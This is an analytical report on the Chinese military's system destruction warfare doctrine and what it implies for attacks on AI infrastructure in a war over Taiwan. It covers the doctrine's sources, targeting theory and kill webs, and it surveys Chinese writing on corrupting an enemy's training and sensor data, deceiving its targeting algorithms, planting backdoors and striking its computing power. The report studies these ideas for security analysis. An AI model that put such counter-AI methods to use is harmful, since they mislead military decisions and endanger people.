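# Chinese system destruction warfare and AI infrastructure as a target in a war over Taiwan

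## The doctrine's origins and its sources

System destruction warfare is the method by which China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), expect to win a modern war. It aims to disable the networks that let an enemy sense, decide and strike, so that the enemy can no longer fight as a whole even if most of its troops, ships and aircraft survive. PLA writers think of each side in a war as an "operational system", made up of all the forces, sensors, command posts, weapons and support that it has networked together for a campaign. They call the contest between two such systems "systems confrontation", which system destruction warfare is meant to win.

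The PLA developed this thinking from the 1990s on, long before anyone ran large AI models. Armed forces and economies now depend more and more on AI infrastructure, meaning the data centres, chips, power supply and network links that companies and governments use to train and run such models. Training means building a model, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, so damage to a training site mostly delays future models. Inference means running the finished model to get answers, such as a chatbot's reply or a label on a satellite photograph, so damage to it takes away answers in current use.

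The question for this report is what the doctrine implies for attacks on AI infrastructure during a war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. China could be the attacker or the target, since it has reasons to attack data centres elsewhere and has its own to lose. The question also bears on a peacetime debate over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal that rival states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

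### The PLA and its network forces

*System Destruction Warfare and the PLA* (Wuthnow, 2026), a briefing for senior enlisted leaders of the US armed forces, describes the People's Liberation Army (PLA) as the army of the Chinese Communist Party. Its officers are party members and swear their oath to the party. Its high command, the Central Military Commission, is a party organ usually led by the party's general secretary, currently Xi Jinping. Five theatre commands run operations in their own regions, and the Eastern Theatre Command would fight a war across the Taiwan Strait.

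Until April 2024 most of the PLA's space, cyber and electronic warfare units belonged to the Strategic Support Force, which Xi set up at the end of 2015 and which later took over the PLA's joint communications networks. Xi then abolished it and split its work among three forces that answer directly to the Central Military Commission. The Aerospace Force runs military space operations, the Cyberspace Force attacks enemy networks, and the Information Support Force runs and defends the PLA's own networks. The defence ministry presented the Information Support Force as the new one (*China calls Information Support Force 'brand-new strategic arm' of PLA*, CGTN, 2024), but the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute thinks it is largely an older communications base under a new name. *'Four services and four arms' lifts CCP control over information warfare*, in The Strategist, reproduces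 the ministry's count, in which these three forces and the Joint Logistic Support Force are the "four arms" alongside the army, navy, air force and Rocket Force. The fifth edition of the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PLA Aerospace Power* still shows this layout.

The division of responsibilities between these forces is not entirely clear. Wuthnow (2025), in *A New Step in China's Military Reform*, says the Information Support Force handles network defence and the Cyberspace Force handles offence, while the US Army intelligence office T2COM G2 (2025) assigns both to the Cyberspace Force. Responsibility for satellite services is still changing. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reorganizes Space Information Support and Assurance Mission* (2026), the Information Support Force has probably taken over all communications management, including satellite links, but may continue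 to share other kinds of space support with the Aerospace Force and civilian operators.

The PLA never explained why it dissolved the Strategic Support Force. Some analysts guessed that corruption was the reason, or that Xi had always meant the force to be a temporary home for young space and cyber units. Wuthnow finds neither explanation convincing and suspects that the force had become an extra layer of management that did little to coordinate the units below it and kept sensitive programmes out of Xi's sight. There is better evidence of what the PLA wants from the replacement. A PLA senior colonel complained of incompatible hardware and software between units, and wrote that commanders in past wars spent 85 per cent of their time processing information and 15 per cent thinking about operations. Integrated networks were supposed to reverse those shares. The figures look more like rhetoric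 than measurement, but the concerns behind them explain why the PLA would take an interest in AI.

### From the Gulf War to "intelligentized" war

Chinese officers took the idea from watching the United States fight. In the Gulf War of 1991 and the Kosovo War of 1999, American-led coalitions beat Iraq and Yugoslavia with stealth aircraft and precision weapons, and neither victory depended on wiping out the losing army. Yugoslavia's forces survived relatively intact but had lost the ability to function together. Engstrom (2018), in *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, finds systems thinking of this kind in hundreds of PLA publications from the late 1990s onwards.

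Saunders (2022), in *PLA Reform and Systems Attack*, lists Kosovo with the Taiwan crisis of 1995–96 as an event that exposed the PLA's weakness and pushed up its budget. Saunders adds that China expects the United States to try to break up the PLA's networks in the same way, so the doctrine is as much about protecting one's own system as attacking the enemy's.

Official strategy changed alongside these debates. The Central Military Commission sets it in "military strategic guidelines", which specify the main opponent, the region where war is most likely, the kind of war to prepare for and the basic principles for fighting it. It has issued four since the Gulf War, all concerning "local" wars, meaning wars limited in area and aims.

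| Year | The kind of war to prepare for | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Local wars under modern, especially high-technology, conditions | The founding speech, by then leader Jiang Zemin, appeared in print only in 2006 |
| 2004 | Local wars under conditions of informationization | A white paper six months after the decision |
| 2014 | Informationized local wars | A white paper in May 2015 |
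| 2019 | Informationized local wars, with the new label "for the new era" | Remarks by Xi and later PLA writing; no published text |

The 1993 guideline broke with earlier doctrine, and the changes since then have been adjustments. Wuthnow, drawing on an earlier study by David Finkelstein, describes the break as a move from a war of annihilation to a campaign against key points. "Informationized" warfare is the PLA's term for war decided by information networks. In 2014 the commission deleted four Chinese characters from the formula, which changed informationized warfare from a condition of future wars to their defining character, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's New Military Strategy*.

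The white paper that revealed this change also committed the PLA to prevailing in "system-vs-system operations", in the official English text, China Daily's *China's Military Strategy* (2015). That sentence is the doctrine's strongest public endorsement. Engstrom calls the PLA's theory of victory "enshrined" in it, which is somewhat generous, because the sentence covers systems confrontation, information dominance, precision strikes and joint operations but does not name system destruction warfare. The Chinese wording is a little more specific than the English, since the Jamestown Foundation translates it as precision strikes on strategic points, where the official translation has only precision strikes.

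AI entered the official vocabulary a few years later. "Intelligentized" warfare is the PLA's name for a next stage in which AI and autonomous systems shape sensing, decisions and strikes. In its 2019 white paper, the Chinese government described this stage as "on the horizon". In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida contrasts this phrase with the 2015 white paper, in which informationized war was still the goal. The PLA's National Defense University revised its main strategy textbook in 2020, partly to keep up with the shift.

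The guideline itself did not change in the same way. Wuthnow and Fravel (2022), in *China's Military Strategy for a 'New Era'*, checked whether the terms for each component of the strategy had changed after January 2019 and found little change beyond the label. As of June 2026, Wuthnow still listed informationized warfare as the basis of Chinese planning and system destruction warfare as a core concept. He now also listed a related concept that uses big data and AI to assess and target an enemy's systems. AI therefore appears in the white papers and in teaching, but there is no public sign that the commission has rebuilt its strategy around it.

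Taiwan has been central to all four guidelines, although the PLA seldom publishes this part of them. The Jamestown Foundation identifies the southeast, meaning Taiwan, as the main direction in the 1993 and 2004 guidelines, and thinks the 2014 guideline widened it to include the Western Pacific. Wang Hongguang, a retired PLA lieutenant general, wrote in 2015 that the Taiwan Strait remained the primary direction for a campaign. Wuthnow's table lists Taiwan alone as the opponent in 1993, and both Taiwan and the United States from 2004.

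### Two words for "system"

In English-language writing on this doctrine, "system" translates at least two Chinese words. A *xitong* is a single system with a specific job, such as a radar network. A *tixi* is a large system of systems that combines several kinds of *xitong* and performs many functions. The PLA's terms for the operational system, systems confrontation and system destruction warfare all use *tixi*. The headline of a 2008 article in a Chinese defence newspaper used a "≠" sign to state that *tixi* confrontation is not *xitong* confrontation.

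The distinction affects what counts as a success. Knocking out a radar network destroys a *xitong*. Whether it damages the *tixi* depends on what else relied on that radar and whether something can take its place. The same goes for a data centre. A planner who follows the doctrine would care less about how many chips a strike destroys than about which command posts, sensors or weapons stop working properly as a result. (This is an inference from the vocabulary, since the texts behind it predate the AI boom.)

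Chinese texts do not always distinguish between *xitong* and *tixi*, however. Engstrom found older texts that use *xitong* for everything, and a PLA glossary from 2011 that applies both words to the same reconnaissance system. The choice of word also depends partly on viewpoint. A personal computer is a *tixi* to someone looking at its motherboard, hard drive and monitor, and a *xitong* to someone running the office network. Similarly, a data centre is both a collection of power, cooling, chips and cabling, any of which an attacker could target, and one element in something larger. When a single Chinese text uses both words, it usually does mean a hierarchy, so the difference matters there.

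### What each kind of source can prove

The weight a Chinese text on targeting deserves depends on who wrote it and what the writer could know. Wuthnow and Fravel separate authoritative sources, which give the official position of the PLA or the party, from "authoritative but not definitive" ones, written by people inside the PLA who probably know its strategy but cannot declare it.

The strategic guidelines rank highest but are the hardest to study, because the commission does not publish their content when it changes them. White papers and official speeches are the nearest substitute. They are good evidence of what the leadership has adopted and is willing to state in public, but poor evidence of what the PLA would hit, because they use general phrases like "precision strikes" and are written with foreign readers in mind. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms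 in the "New Era"* treats the 2019 white paper as partly signalling and propaganda.

Most of the detail comes from teaching texts. The best known is the *Science of Military Strategy*, a title that two rival institutions have used for separate books. The Academy of Military Sciences published editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013, and the National Defense University published editions in 1999 and 2015 and revisions in 2017 and 2020. The university trains commanders from senior colonel upwards, and a lieutenant general led the team behind the 2020 revision. The Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* calls these books "doctrinal teaching materials" rather than doctrine as such, but judges it likely that their authors had seen the classified guidelines. A passage in one of them therefore shows what the PLA wants its senior officers to think, but not whether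 anyone has written a plan on that basis. Much of the prose is also abstract enough to fit any army.

Texts on how to run a campaign would be more useful for questions about targets, but they are older. When that review appeared in 2021, the PLA's standard volume on campaigns dated from 2006. The five component systems and four types of target that Western analysts usually cite come from books of this kind. Several of these books date from around 2010 to 2013, before planners had large AI data centres to consider.

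The PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, is less authoritative and needs more careful reading. Some of its articles restate official policy, and counting how often a phrase appears across many issues can help date a decision. The Jamestown Foundation inferred that the 2014 guideline took effect that summer partly because 38 of the paper's 50 uses of the new slogan came after mid-August. A signed article by a lecturer or staff officer shows only that officers are discussing an idea and that editors found it fit to print. Such articles can disagree with one another. Iida's survey of the paper and similar outlets found some writers who saw intelligentized warfare as a military revolution, others who saw it as the highest form of informationized warfare, and at least one who combined the two views. Several articles making the same argument over some years, from institutions close to the commission,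 would be stronger evidence.

The authority of a journal article depends on who wrote it. A piece in *China Military Science* by someone from the Academy of Military Sciences ranks near the teaching texts. Writers employed by state firms, and the magazines those firms publish, rank lowest. One writer in Iida's survey, for example, worked for China Electronics Technology Group, a state company that makes military electronics, and urged China to concentrate on "disruptive technologies" such as AI. Engineers there may know a great deal about what is technically possible, but they also have products to sell, and by Wuthnow and Fravel's test of access to strategy they have little authority on whom the PLA would attack. This matters for AI infrastructure because the more recent and specific a Chinese text about data centres is, the more likely it is to come from these low-ranking sources.

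Secrecy limits all of these sources. Engstrom warns that the PLA may have made advances it considers too sensitive to publish, and that much of what it does publish is aspirational and describes equipment it had not yet fielded. The PLA might therefore attack kinds of targets that the published texts don't mention, and it might be unable to carry out attacks that they describe in detail.

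## How the PLA chooses what to attack in an enemy system

The PLA teaches its planners to pick targets by working out how much the rest of an enemy's operational system depends on each part. Hu Xiaomin and Ying Fucheng, who edited a 2003 PLA book on joint firepower that Engstrom draws on, wanted planners to know each part's "degree of influence" on the whole so that they could find the "bottlenecks". The parts worth attacking are nodes, the points in a network that other parts depend on, such as command posts, relays or data centres. *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts* lists strikes on key nodes among the main ideas of the PLA's 1999 operations manual. Burke, Gunness and colleagues, who wrote the paper, think a later concept, "target-centric warfare", is the PLA's means of defeating an operational system.

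This method does not produce a standard list of targets. The PLA assembles most of its own operational system only as a campaign approaches, to suit that campaign and opponent. Engstrom suspects that PLA authors expect enemy systems to be similarly tailored, which would help explain why they describe types of targets but rarely name specific ones. Secrecy may be another reason.

### The five component systems

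Most PLA authors divide an operational system into five component systems: command, firepower strike, information confrontation, reconnaissance intelligence, and support. Some count four because they merge firepower strike with information confrontation, and others count as many as seven. Engstrom finds essentially the same functions in every version.

Engstrom's sources use this scheme mainly to describe the PLA's own forces. *Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training*, a June 2025 US Army article by Freese, applies it to the enemy's forces and lists targets that would fall under each heading, from the national level down to the battlefield.

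| Component system | What it does | Some of the enemy targets Freese lists |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Makes decisions and sends orders to every unit | National and theatre command centres, allied headquarters, corps command posts |
| Firepower strike | Attacks physically on land, at sea, in the air and in space | Airfields, warships, artillery, satellite navigation, nuclear bases |
| Information confrontation | Jams, hacks and demoralises the enemy, and protects its own side from the same | Satellite communications, national communications networks, early-warning radars |
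| Reconnaissance intelligence | Finds and tracks targets and gives warning of attack | Satellite ground stations, intelligence agencies' facilities, uncrewed aircraft |
| Support | Supplies, moves and repairs the force, and provides it with maps, weather forecasts and communications | Ports, airports, road and rail hubs |

The command system has three layers: the commanders and their staffs, the posts they work from, and the information system that connects them to their units. In 2013, PLA authors called the control software and equipment within that information system its "heart and brain". Years before the current AI boom, they expected these tools to compare possible deployments, propose options to the commander and draft orders.

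The same authors' scheme has an obvious place for a data centre. It includes a "military information infrastructure" that links all the command levels, processes and stores their data, and runs over civilian as well as military networks. A commercial data centre that handled a theatre headquarters' data would fit this description, while a similar building next door that served only video streaming would not. (This is an inference. The books describe the PLA's own networks and do not discuss attacks on commercial data centres.)

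Freese's list contains no data centres; the closest entries are national communications networks and intelligence facilities. The list is a US training aid that sorts things an enemy could attack into the PLA's categories. As its inclusion of American nuclear bases shows, it is not evidence that the PLA would attack everything on it in a war over Taiwan.

### The four types of target

PLA authors divide what an enemy has into five component systems, then use a second classification, which applies to all five, to decide what to attack. Engstrom finds four types of target: flows of information, essential functions, the physical network of nodes, and timing. This is roughly their order of importance, though PLA writers still debate it. Engstrom's footnotes for the list mostly cite a 2012 textbook, *Lectures on the Science of Joint Campaigns*.

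**Flows of information** come first because every other function needs them. The textbook recommends attacking data links and important sites in the information network, and the links that keep commanders informed matter most. A unit that loses its links becomes "information isolated". For example, an early-warning aircraft might spot incoming missiles that a battery on the ground could shoot down. If the attacker jams the link between the aircraft and the battery, the battery learns of the missiles too late, even though both and their crews are unharmed.

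**Essential functions** are the jobs the system cannot do without, such as command, reconnaissance, firepower, protection and support. An attacker might break into the computers of an air operations centre, which assigns targets to aircraft. The aircraft could still fly and the radios would still work, but the crews would have no coherent plan to follow. The textbook counts mistakes as well as failures, so an attacker who fed the centre false aircraft positions could do as much harm as one who shut it down. PLA writers on AI later applied similar reasoning to data and algorithms.

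**The physical network of nodes**, which PLA authors call the "operational architecture", includes the sites and equipment that carry out those functions, and the connections between them. Attacking an air defence network's architecture would mean going after its radars, relay stations, command posts and launchers across a whole region. Engstrom points out that this takes many successful precision strikes. Attacks on the architecture and on essential functions overlap, since a missile that destroys a command post does both. An attack on the architecture is larger in scale because the attacker tries to remove the places where a function could restart, rather than hoping that a few hits will stop it.

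**Timing** concerns the cycle that PLA authors call "reconnaissance-control-attack-evaluation": find a target, decide what to do about it, strike it and check the result. If an attacker destroys an enemy missile launcher just before it is ordered to fire, the enemy must notice the loss, choose another launcher and run the cycle again, and by then its target may have moved. PLA authors also suggest using surprise to upset the enemy's tempo. A force might withdraw just as the enemy attacks, leaving nothing to hit, or mass its best units so that the enemy has to rush.

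Freese, relying on a translated PLA book about joint operations, writes that the PLA attacks command first, then advanced weapons, then support, and finally morale. This order can be reconciled with Engstrom's because the data links that Engstrom's sources value most are those that serve commanders. Both accounts put the enemy's ability to decide and communicate ahead of its weapons. Freese adds that Chinese forces prefer nodes that are weak as well as vital, so they might rank a poorly defended relay above the heavily defended headquarters it serves.

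The PLA also has to choose between physical attack and jamming or hacking. Its books use the term "information facilities destruction" for destroying facilities that an attacker cannot disable by electronic or network means. The attacker would use missiles that home in on radar signals, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, ordinary firepower and sabotage by special forces. The definition implies that physical destruction is the fallback. Freese likewise writes that non-lethal attacks may be the main effort, with lethal ones in support.

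Hacking covers several methods. In a "barrage attack", many computers flood one machine or network with requests until it stops responding. In a "command attack", the intruder gains an administrator's powers and uses them to shut the system down or change its clock. These methods can be reversible and can reach buildings outside missile range, but unlike a missile strike, they require the intruder to get into the network beforehand and stay hidden there.

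### The theory of victory

The doctrine holds that an enemy whose operational system stops working "loses the will and ability to resist," a phrase from a 2010 PLA book. PLA authors describe three ways to bring this about: weakening the system's structure, breaking the coordination between its parts, and disrupting its procedures. They sometimes express the reasoning as arithmetic. A well-connected force is worth more than the sum of its parts (1 + 1 > 2), and one that has lost an important part can be worth less than the sum (1 + 1 < 2).

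The theory depends on four premises that are easy to overlook.

One assumption behind system destruction warfare is that the attacker can find the right nodes. Photographs show where a building is, but not which units depend on it or what would replace it. The attacker also needs to know whether the strike worked, and an enemy that has switched to a backup may look much the same from outside as one that has gone silent. According to Engstrom's sources, this kind of war requires finding targets and assessing damage in every domain in real time, which would be very difficult for any intelligence service.

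The PLA also assumes that damage spreads through an enemy system. The inequality 1 + 1 < 2 holds when units rely on a connection and perform badly without it. Units that have practised working alone lose efficiency when the connection fails but can carry on with their last orders.

The theory also depends on repair being slow compared with the pace of the campaign. PLA authors do not assume that repairs to their own networks will be slow. The guidance on "network recovery" that Engstrom summarises calls for staff to restore a system from an earlier saved state, bring back its critical parts first, restart it, or replace what has broken, all as fast as possible. If the PLA expects these measures to work, it has to expect them to work for the United States too.

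Finally, the attacker's own system has to survive during the attack. Some PLA authors advise a commander whose system is weaker than the enemy's to compensate with greater numbers and to concentrate the best units in the main force. This is hard to reconcile with a different PLA textbook, which advises against committing more elite units than necessary because concentrated forces are a liability in modern war.

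The wars that inspired the doctrine were a weak test of these premises. Iraq in 1991 and Yugoslavia in 1999 faced far stronger coalitions and could do little against the networks directing the attacks on them. Yugoslavia gave in with most of its army intact, but a large power with spare capacity and the means to hit back might not.

The weakest part of the theory is the idea that an enemy who loses the ability to fight will also lose the will. PLA authors seem to recognise this, because they treat psychological attack as a separate task with its own methods, including broadcasts, leaflets and false information meant to mislead enemy commanders. Paralysis can also prepare for destruction rather than replace it. In Freese's account, isolating enemy formations makes it possible to surround and annihilate them.

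### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows why attacks on nodes are attractive and how an enemy can defeat them. The numbers are an illustration, not PLA data. Take the cycle of reconnaissance, control, attack and evaluation, and suppose that each stage works 90 per cent of the time. All four have to work, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is:

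0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66

A force with four rather good stages therefore fails about a third of the time before anyone attacks it. Now suppose the attacker jams the control stage so that it works only 30 per cent of the time:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.22

The chain's success rate has fallen by two-thirds, although three of its four stages work as well as before. Cutting any other stage's success rate by two-thirds would have had the same effect, because the chain's rate is the product of all four. In a simple chain, then, the attacker can choose whichever stage is easiest to reach.

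The choice matters more when several chains share a stage. Suppose ten missile launchers take orders from one control centre, and each fires once, with an average of 6.6 successful strikes in total. If the attacker destroys one launcher, the average falls to 5.9. If the attacker instead cuts the control centre to 30 per cent, the average falls to 2.2. The attacker would have to destroy about seven launchers to do as much harm. A planner would call the control centre a bottleneck, and this is a simple example of the case for system destruction warfare.

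The defender's answer is a backup. Give the control stage a second centre that works 90 per cent of the time and does not depend on the first. Control now fails only when both centres fail, which happens 0.7 × 0.1 = 7 per cent of the time, so it works 93 per cent of the time:

0.9 × 0.93 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.68

That is slightly better than before the attack, because the damaged centre still works sometimes. The attacker could also attack the backup, but cutting both centres to 30 per cent leaves the chain at 37 per cent, so two successful attacks do less damage than one did before.

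This assumes that the two centres fail independently. If both send their orders through the same satellite link, and the attacker cuts that link's reliability to 30 per cent, the control stage works about 30 per cent of the time however good the centres are, and the chain is back at 22 per cent. An attacker facing a network with many spare parts would therefore look for something the spares share, such as a link, a power supply or a piece of software. This may be partly why the PLA puts flows of information first on its list.

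### Kill chains, kill webs and Chinese research on them

Military planners call the sequence in this example a kill chain, a term that goes back to John Jumper, a US Air Force general. Adding the second control centre turns the chain into a very small kill web, which has more than one route from finding a target to striking it.

Welch, Broyles and colleagues (2026), at the American research organisation CNA, studied what Chinese researchers write about these ideas. They also use a third term, the kill mesh, which has so many possible routes that algorithms have to choose among them. A mesh is harder to break than a web, but its behaviour may be less predictable. The study, published in July 2026, draws on a large and fairly recent body of Chinese articles by researchers with ties to China's military and national security institutions. Almost half of the articles acknowledged government or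 military funding, which suggests that the subject is a priority, although funding does not prove that the PLA will adopt the result.

The Chinese researchers treat kill chains and webs as American inventions that China should adapt to its own problems. Some work out the rules for building a web or try to generate one. Others model a web's nodes mathematically, devise measures of how well a chain performs, or run simulations to test their designs. A smaller body of work covers the hardware and software that would connect sensors, command units and weapons. The researchers want webs that are fast, precise and able to repair themselves after damage. They usually measure progress against the United States and imply that China must be able to complete its kill chain faster than the United States can.

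Welch and colleagues find that Chinese researchers also hope to use this research to identify key nodes and so improve the targeting of an enemy's reconnaissance, communication, command and strike nodes. The same kind of model could serve for defence, because a relay whose removal causes many routes to fail is a target in the enemy's network and needs a backup in one's own. The mathematics is easier than getting the accurate intelligence that a model of the enemy's network depends on. If the model omitted a backup, planners could expect 22 per cent where the true figure was 68.

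To assess China's progress, Welch and colleagues distinguish between conceptualising kill webs, developing the technology for them and deploying them. Most of the published research is conceptual, though there is some evidence of development, including patents. The researchers found no detailed account of the PLA using kill webs, only a short defence ministry statement about improving kill chains in recent exercises.

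This gap is hard to interpret. Academic journals publish concepts more readily than operational details, and the PLA would have good reason to keep a working kill web secret. Welch and colleagues note that the Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military and remarks by US Space Force leaders point to more progress than the Chinese articles reveal. They also judge that the researchers' ambitions far exceed what the PLA has demonstrated. Both can be true, since a military may have some fast and dangerous kill chains without the flexible webs its engineers describe.

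### Can an adaptive network defeat the method?

Kill webs are the basis for a serious objection to system destruction warfare. If a network can send information by another route and hand a task to another weapon, losing a node does little harm, and the attacker may use up scarce missiles on parts the enemy can replace. American planners have been working towards networks of this kind. Mosaic Warfare, a concept from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, would combine many smaller sensors and weapons as needed. Joint All-Domain Command and Control is a US effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. Chinese researchers follow both closely and want resilient webs for the PLA, which concedes much of the objection.

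The doctrine does contain a reply, though PLA authors tend to make its points separately. The attack on timing is already based on the expectation that the enemy will adapt. When a launcher is destroyed just before it fires, the enemy finds a replacement, and the damage is the time this takes. Suppose, for illustration, that a ship stays within range for 20 minutes and each run through the undamaged chain takes ten. The defenders get two attempts at 66 per cent each, which gives them an 88 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. After the attack, the backup restores the chain to 68 per cent, but rerouting doubles the time per attempt. The defenders now get only one attempt, so their chance of success drops from 88 to 68 per cent, even though each attempt is no less reliable than before.

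The PLA also does not need the enemy's network to stay broken. Burke and colleagues report that PLA researchers would like information, air and maritime superiority throughout a campaign, but regard temporary superiority during its critical phases as more realistic. A few hours of confusion among the defenders during the crossing could help an invasion fleet more than lasting damage a week later. The PLA therefore needs to assume only that repairs will take longer than the critical phase, not that they will be slow. But it has to get its timing right and coordinate many attacks at once, which puts a heavier load on its own command system.

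The last part of the reply is that an attacker can strike whatever the alternative routes share. How well this works depends on the network. A force with two headquarters and one satellite link has an obvious weak point, while a force with several independent links, and crews who know what to do when all of them fail, may have none that an attacker can find in time. A list of critical nodes also goes out of date sooner the more freely the network rearranges itself. The objection is therefore strongest against the premise that the attacker can identify the right nodes.

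A kill mesh makes this problem worse for the attacker, who cannot easily predict which route the next strike will take. It also creates a new dependency on the computers that run the algorithms for choosing the route. Losing one of these computers matters little if they are spread across the force. But if the algorithms run in a few large facilities, every route depends on those buildings and the links to them, much as both control centres in the example depended on one satellite link.

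## How AI made data, algorithms and computing power into targets

Intelligentized warfare adds a new dependence on software to the older theory. In informationized war, networks carry reports to people, who interpret them and decide what to do. Software does part of that work in intelligentized war. It might label the ships in a satellite photograph, estimate the purpose of an approaching drone, or propose which launcher should fire at which target. A force that fights this way can make serious mistakes even when every radar, radio and headquarters works, because the software may be at fault.

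PLA writers want this software mainly for speed. An article in PLA Daily (2021) put the time from observing a target to acting on it at about three days in the Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, and almost zero for the armed drones of the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war. These figures are not directly comparable, since a drone that strikes what its own camera finds has a simpler task than the staff of an air campaign. But they explain why the article considers decisions based only on a commander's experience too slow.

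AI also helps with the older method of picking targets. An earlier PLA Daily article (2021) predicted that software that sorts sensor reports and internet material would, together with human judgement, identify the core of an enemy's command system. This makes the software itself a target for the enemy.

### From sources of strength to targets

*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a CNA study, gives an early account of this thinking. It reviews 52 articles from six Chinese outlets with party, government or military ties, published between October 2017, when Xi told the PLA to speed up its adoption of AI, and December 2020. More than two-thirds of the articles came from PLA Daily, and authors from the Academy of Military Sciences wrote over a quarter.

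The 52 articles shared no definition of intelligentized warfare, but there was more agreement about what it depends on, with 31 discussing data, algorithms or computing power. Li Dapeng, in *China Youth Daily* in 2019, compared algorithms to intelligence, computing power to speed and data to resources.

The authors also expected each side to deny, degrade or manipulate the data, algorithms and computing power of the other's forces. They noted that AI systems need electricity, networks and command centres, that bad data can mislead them, and that they cope poorly with unfamiliar situations. Much of this discussion came under "cognitive warfare", which means influencing what an enemy perceives and thinks. The aim was therefore often to make a commander misjudge the battle, whether by breaking the machines or by other means.

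Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that these outlets are not research journals and that their writers' opinions may not reflect what the technology can do. One writer, for example, cited unnamed media reports that the US military had used a brain-control weapon to make Iraqi insurgents surrender in 2007. The survey is good evidence that the three-part list was common among Chinese military writers by 2020, but it reveals little about the PLA's ability to act on it.

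Some of those writers already saw data, algorithms and computing power as things to fight over. An article in PLA Daily (2020) urged the PLA to build advantages in all three and predicted that the first contest would be for control of data. It called the goal *zhizhiquan*, or "command of intelligence", a term modelled on the Chinese terms for command of the air and the sea.

The most direct statement came in a May 2025 article, also in PLA Daily. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), the article described "counter-AI" operations against an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power, and argued that the most reliable way to "break intelligence" was to hit all three at once. Defense One does not name the author, so the article's authority is hard to judge, though it appeared in a series on intelligentized warfare.

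The wish to win a contest over data and models also exists outside China. In *From Data to Victory*, Goldman and Grossman (2026) urge the US military to pursue "analytic superiority", an advantage in collecting data, building models from it and deploying those models.

Engineers and academics in the PLA write more about protecting AI than attacking it. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026), reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with PLA ties, along with officers' public statements and news reports. Most of the technical work it describes would improve the PLA's own kill chains, for example by recognising targets, tracking ships or planning strikes. Its chapter on vulnerabilities mainly concerns what an enemy, or the software's own errors, could do to the PLA.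 Those worries show which parts of a military AI system Chinese specialists consider fragile.

### Data

A military AI system needs training data to learn, for example, what a destroyer looks like on radar, and live sensor data to detect what is there now. If an attacker cuts off the live data, the model has nothing to work on and its users soon notice. If the attacker corrupts the data, the model keeps producing normal-looking answers that its users may act on. The PLA's 2012 textbook on joint campaigns made an earlier version of this argument, which counted an enemy's mistakes as well as its failures.

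Defense One describes Chinese proposals that include decoys, disguises that change how a vehicle appears to sensors, and false or contaminated data. These would affect an enemy's picture of the battlefield without requiring access to its computers.

Defense One also recounts an exercise at Zhurihe, a PLA training ground in the Gobi Desert. The "Blue" side, which had AI-assisted targeting, bombarded what looked like the "Red" side's artillery. Many of the targets were decoys, and Blue revealed its own positions by firing at them. It had lost more than half its firing units by the time it began to move. The PLA controlled both sides, so the result is weak evidence of how an American force would fare. Decoys also fool people, and armies used them long before AI. The scale of the error may be new, because every unit that relies on the same model can make the same mistake at once.

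PLA researchers also complain that they have too little data of their own. Wang and colleagues found this problem in work on complex air combat and on undersea warfare, where sensors are limited and few datasets exist. Proposed remedies include collecting more data, using common measurement standards, and generating artificial data. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examined 59 earlier Chinese journal articles, published from 2020 to 2022, on obstacles to military AI and found similar concerns about collecting, managing and analysing data. Scarce data probably makes deception easier, since a model trained on few examples of real combat has less to compare a false one with.

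In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, an article in a Taiwanese navy journal, Chang Chih-wei (2026) fears that Chinese AI could fill gaps in the PLA's picture of the battlefield and find forces that Taiwan had hidden. Chang wants the navy to respond with contaminated data and deception. Both sides might therefore attack data in a war over Taiwan, and both would have reason to distrust their own systems' output.

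### Algorithms

Algorithms turn data into labels, forecasts or recommendations. In current military AI, the algorithm is often a trained model, a file that people can copy. Destroying one copy achieves little if others exist, which may be why the Chinese proposals concentrate on ways to mislead algorithms.

Defense One reports that PLA analysts want planners to study how an enemy's algorithms make decisions and then manoeuvre in ways the algorithms were not trained to handle. The idea relies on the algorithms' inflexibility, which Chinese writers had identified by 2020. A misled algorithm might rank the wrong target first or send drones to search an empty patch of sea.

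It also requires knowledge that an attacker may not have. The enemy keeps its models secret and can retrain or replace them, and a trick that works on one version may fail on the next. The PLA would face the same difficulty as a planner who misses a backup when mapping an enemy's network, but software can change much faster than radars and relay stations.

Chinese authors often write about contests between algorithms without having sabotage in mind, so counting every such phrase as a plan to attack enemy AI would exaggerate the evidence. Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming (2026), of the PLA's National Defense University, wrote in *Science and Technology Daily* that "algorithm confrontation" would become more important. They were discussing drones and the defences against them, so the phrase covers one side's software outperforming the other's. A *People's Daily* article on electronic warfare from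 1 January 2026 uses such language in the same way. According to Chinascope's English summary, it predicts that algorithms will become decisive in combat and recommends spare communication links and mobile monitoring stations.

PLA researchers also worry about their own algorithms. Wang and colleagues cite work on hidden "backdoors" that would let an enemy into an AI system, and a framework from the PLA Army Research Institute for assessing how vulnerable different systems are. Others worry about errors that occur without enemy interference. A model may "hallucinate", producing false information, or trap its users in an "information cocoon" by steering them away from other sources and explanations. Such errors would help an attacker, because a commander who receives a strange recommendation may not be able to tell sabotage from an ordinary fault.

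### Computing power

Computing power determines how much data a force can process and how quickly. Chai Shan wrote in PLA Daily in 2019 that intelligentized war is impossible without strong computing power, no matter how complete the data or how advanced the algorithms. The 2020 PLA Daily article recommended using supercomputers and the cloud to combine reports and assess targets.

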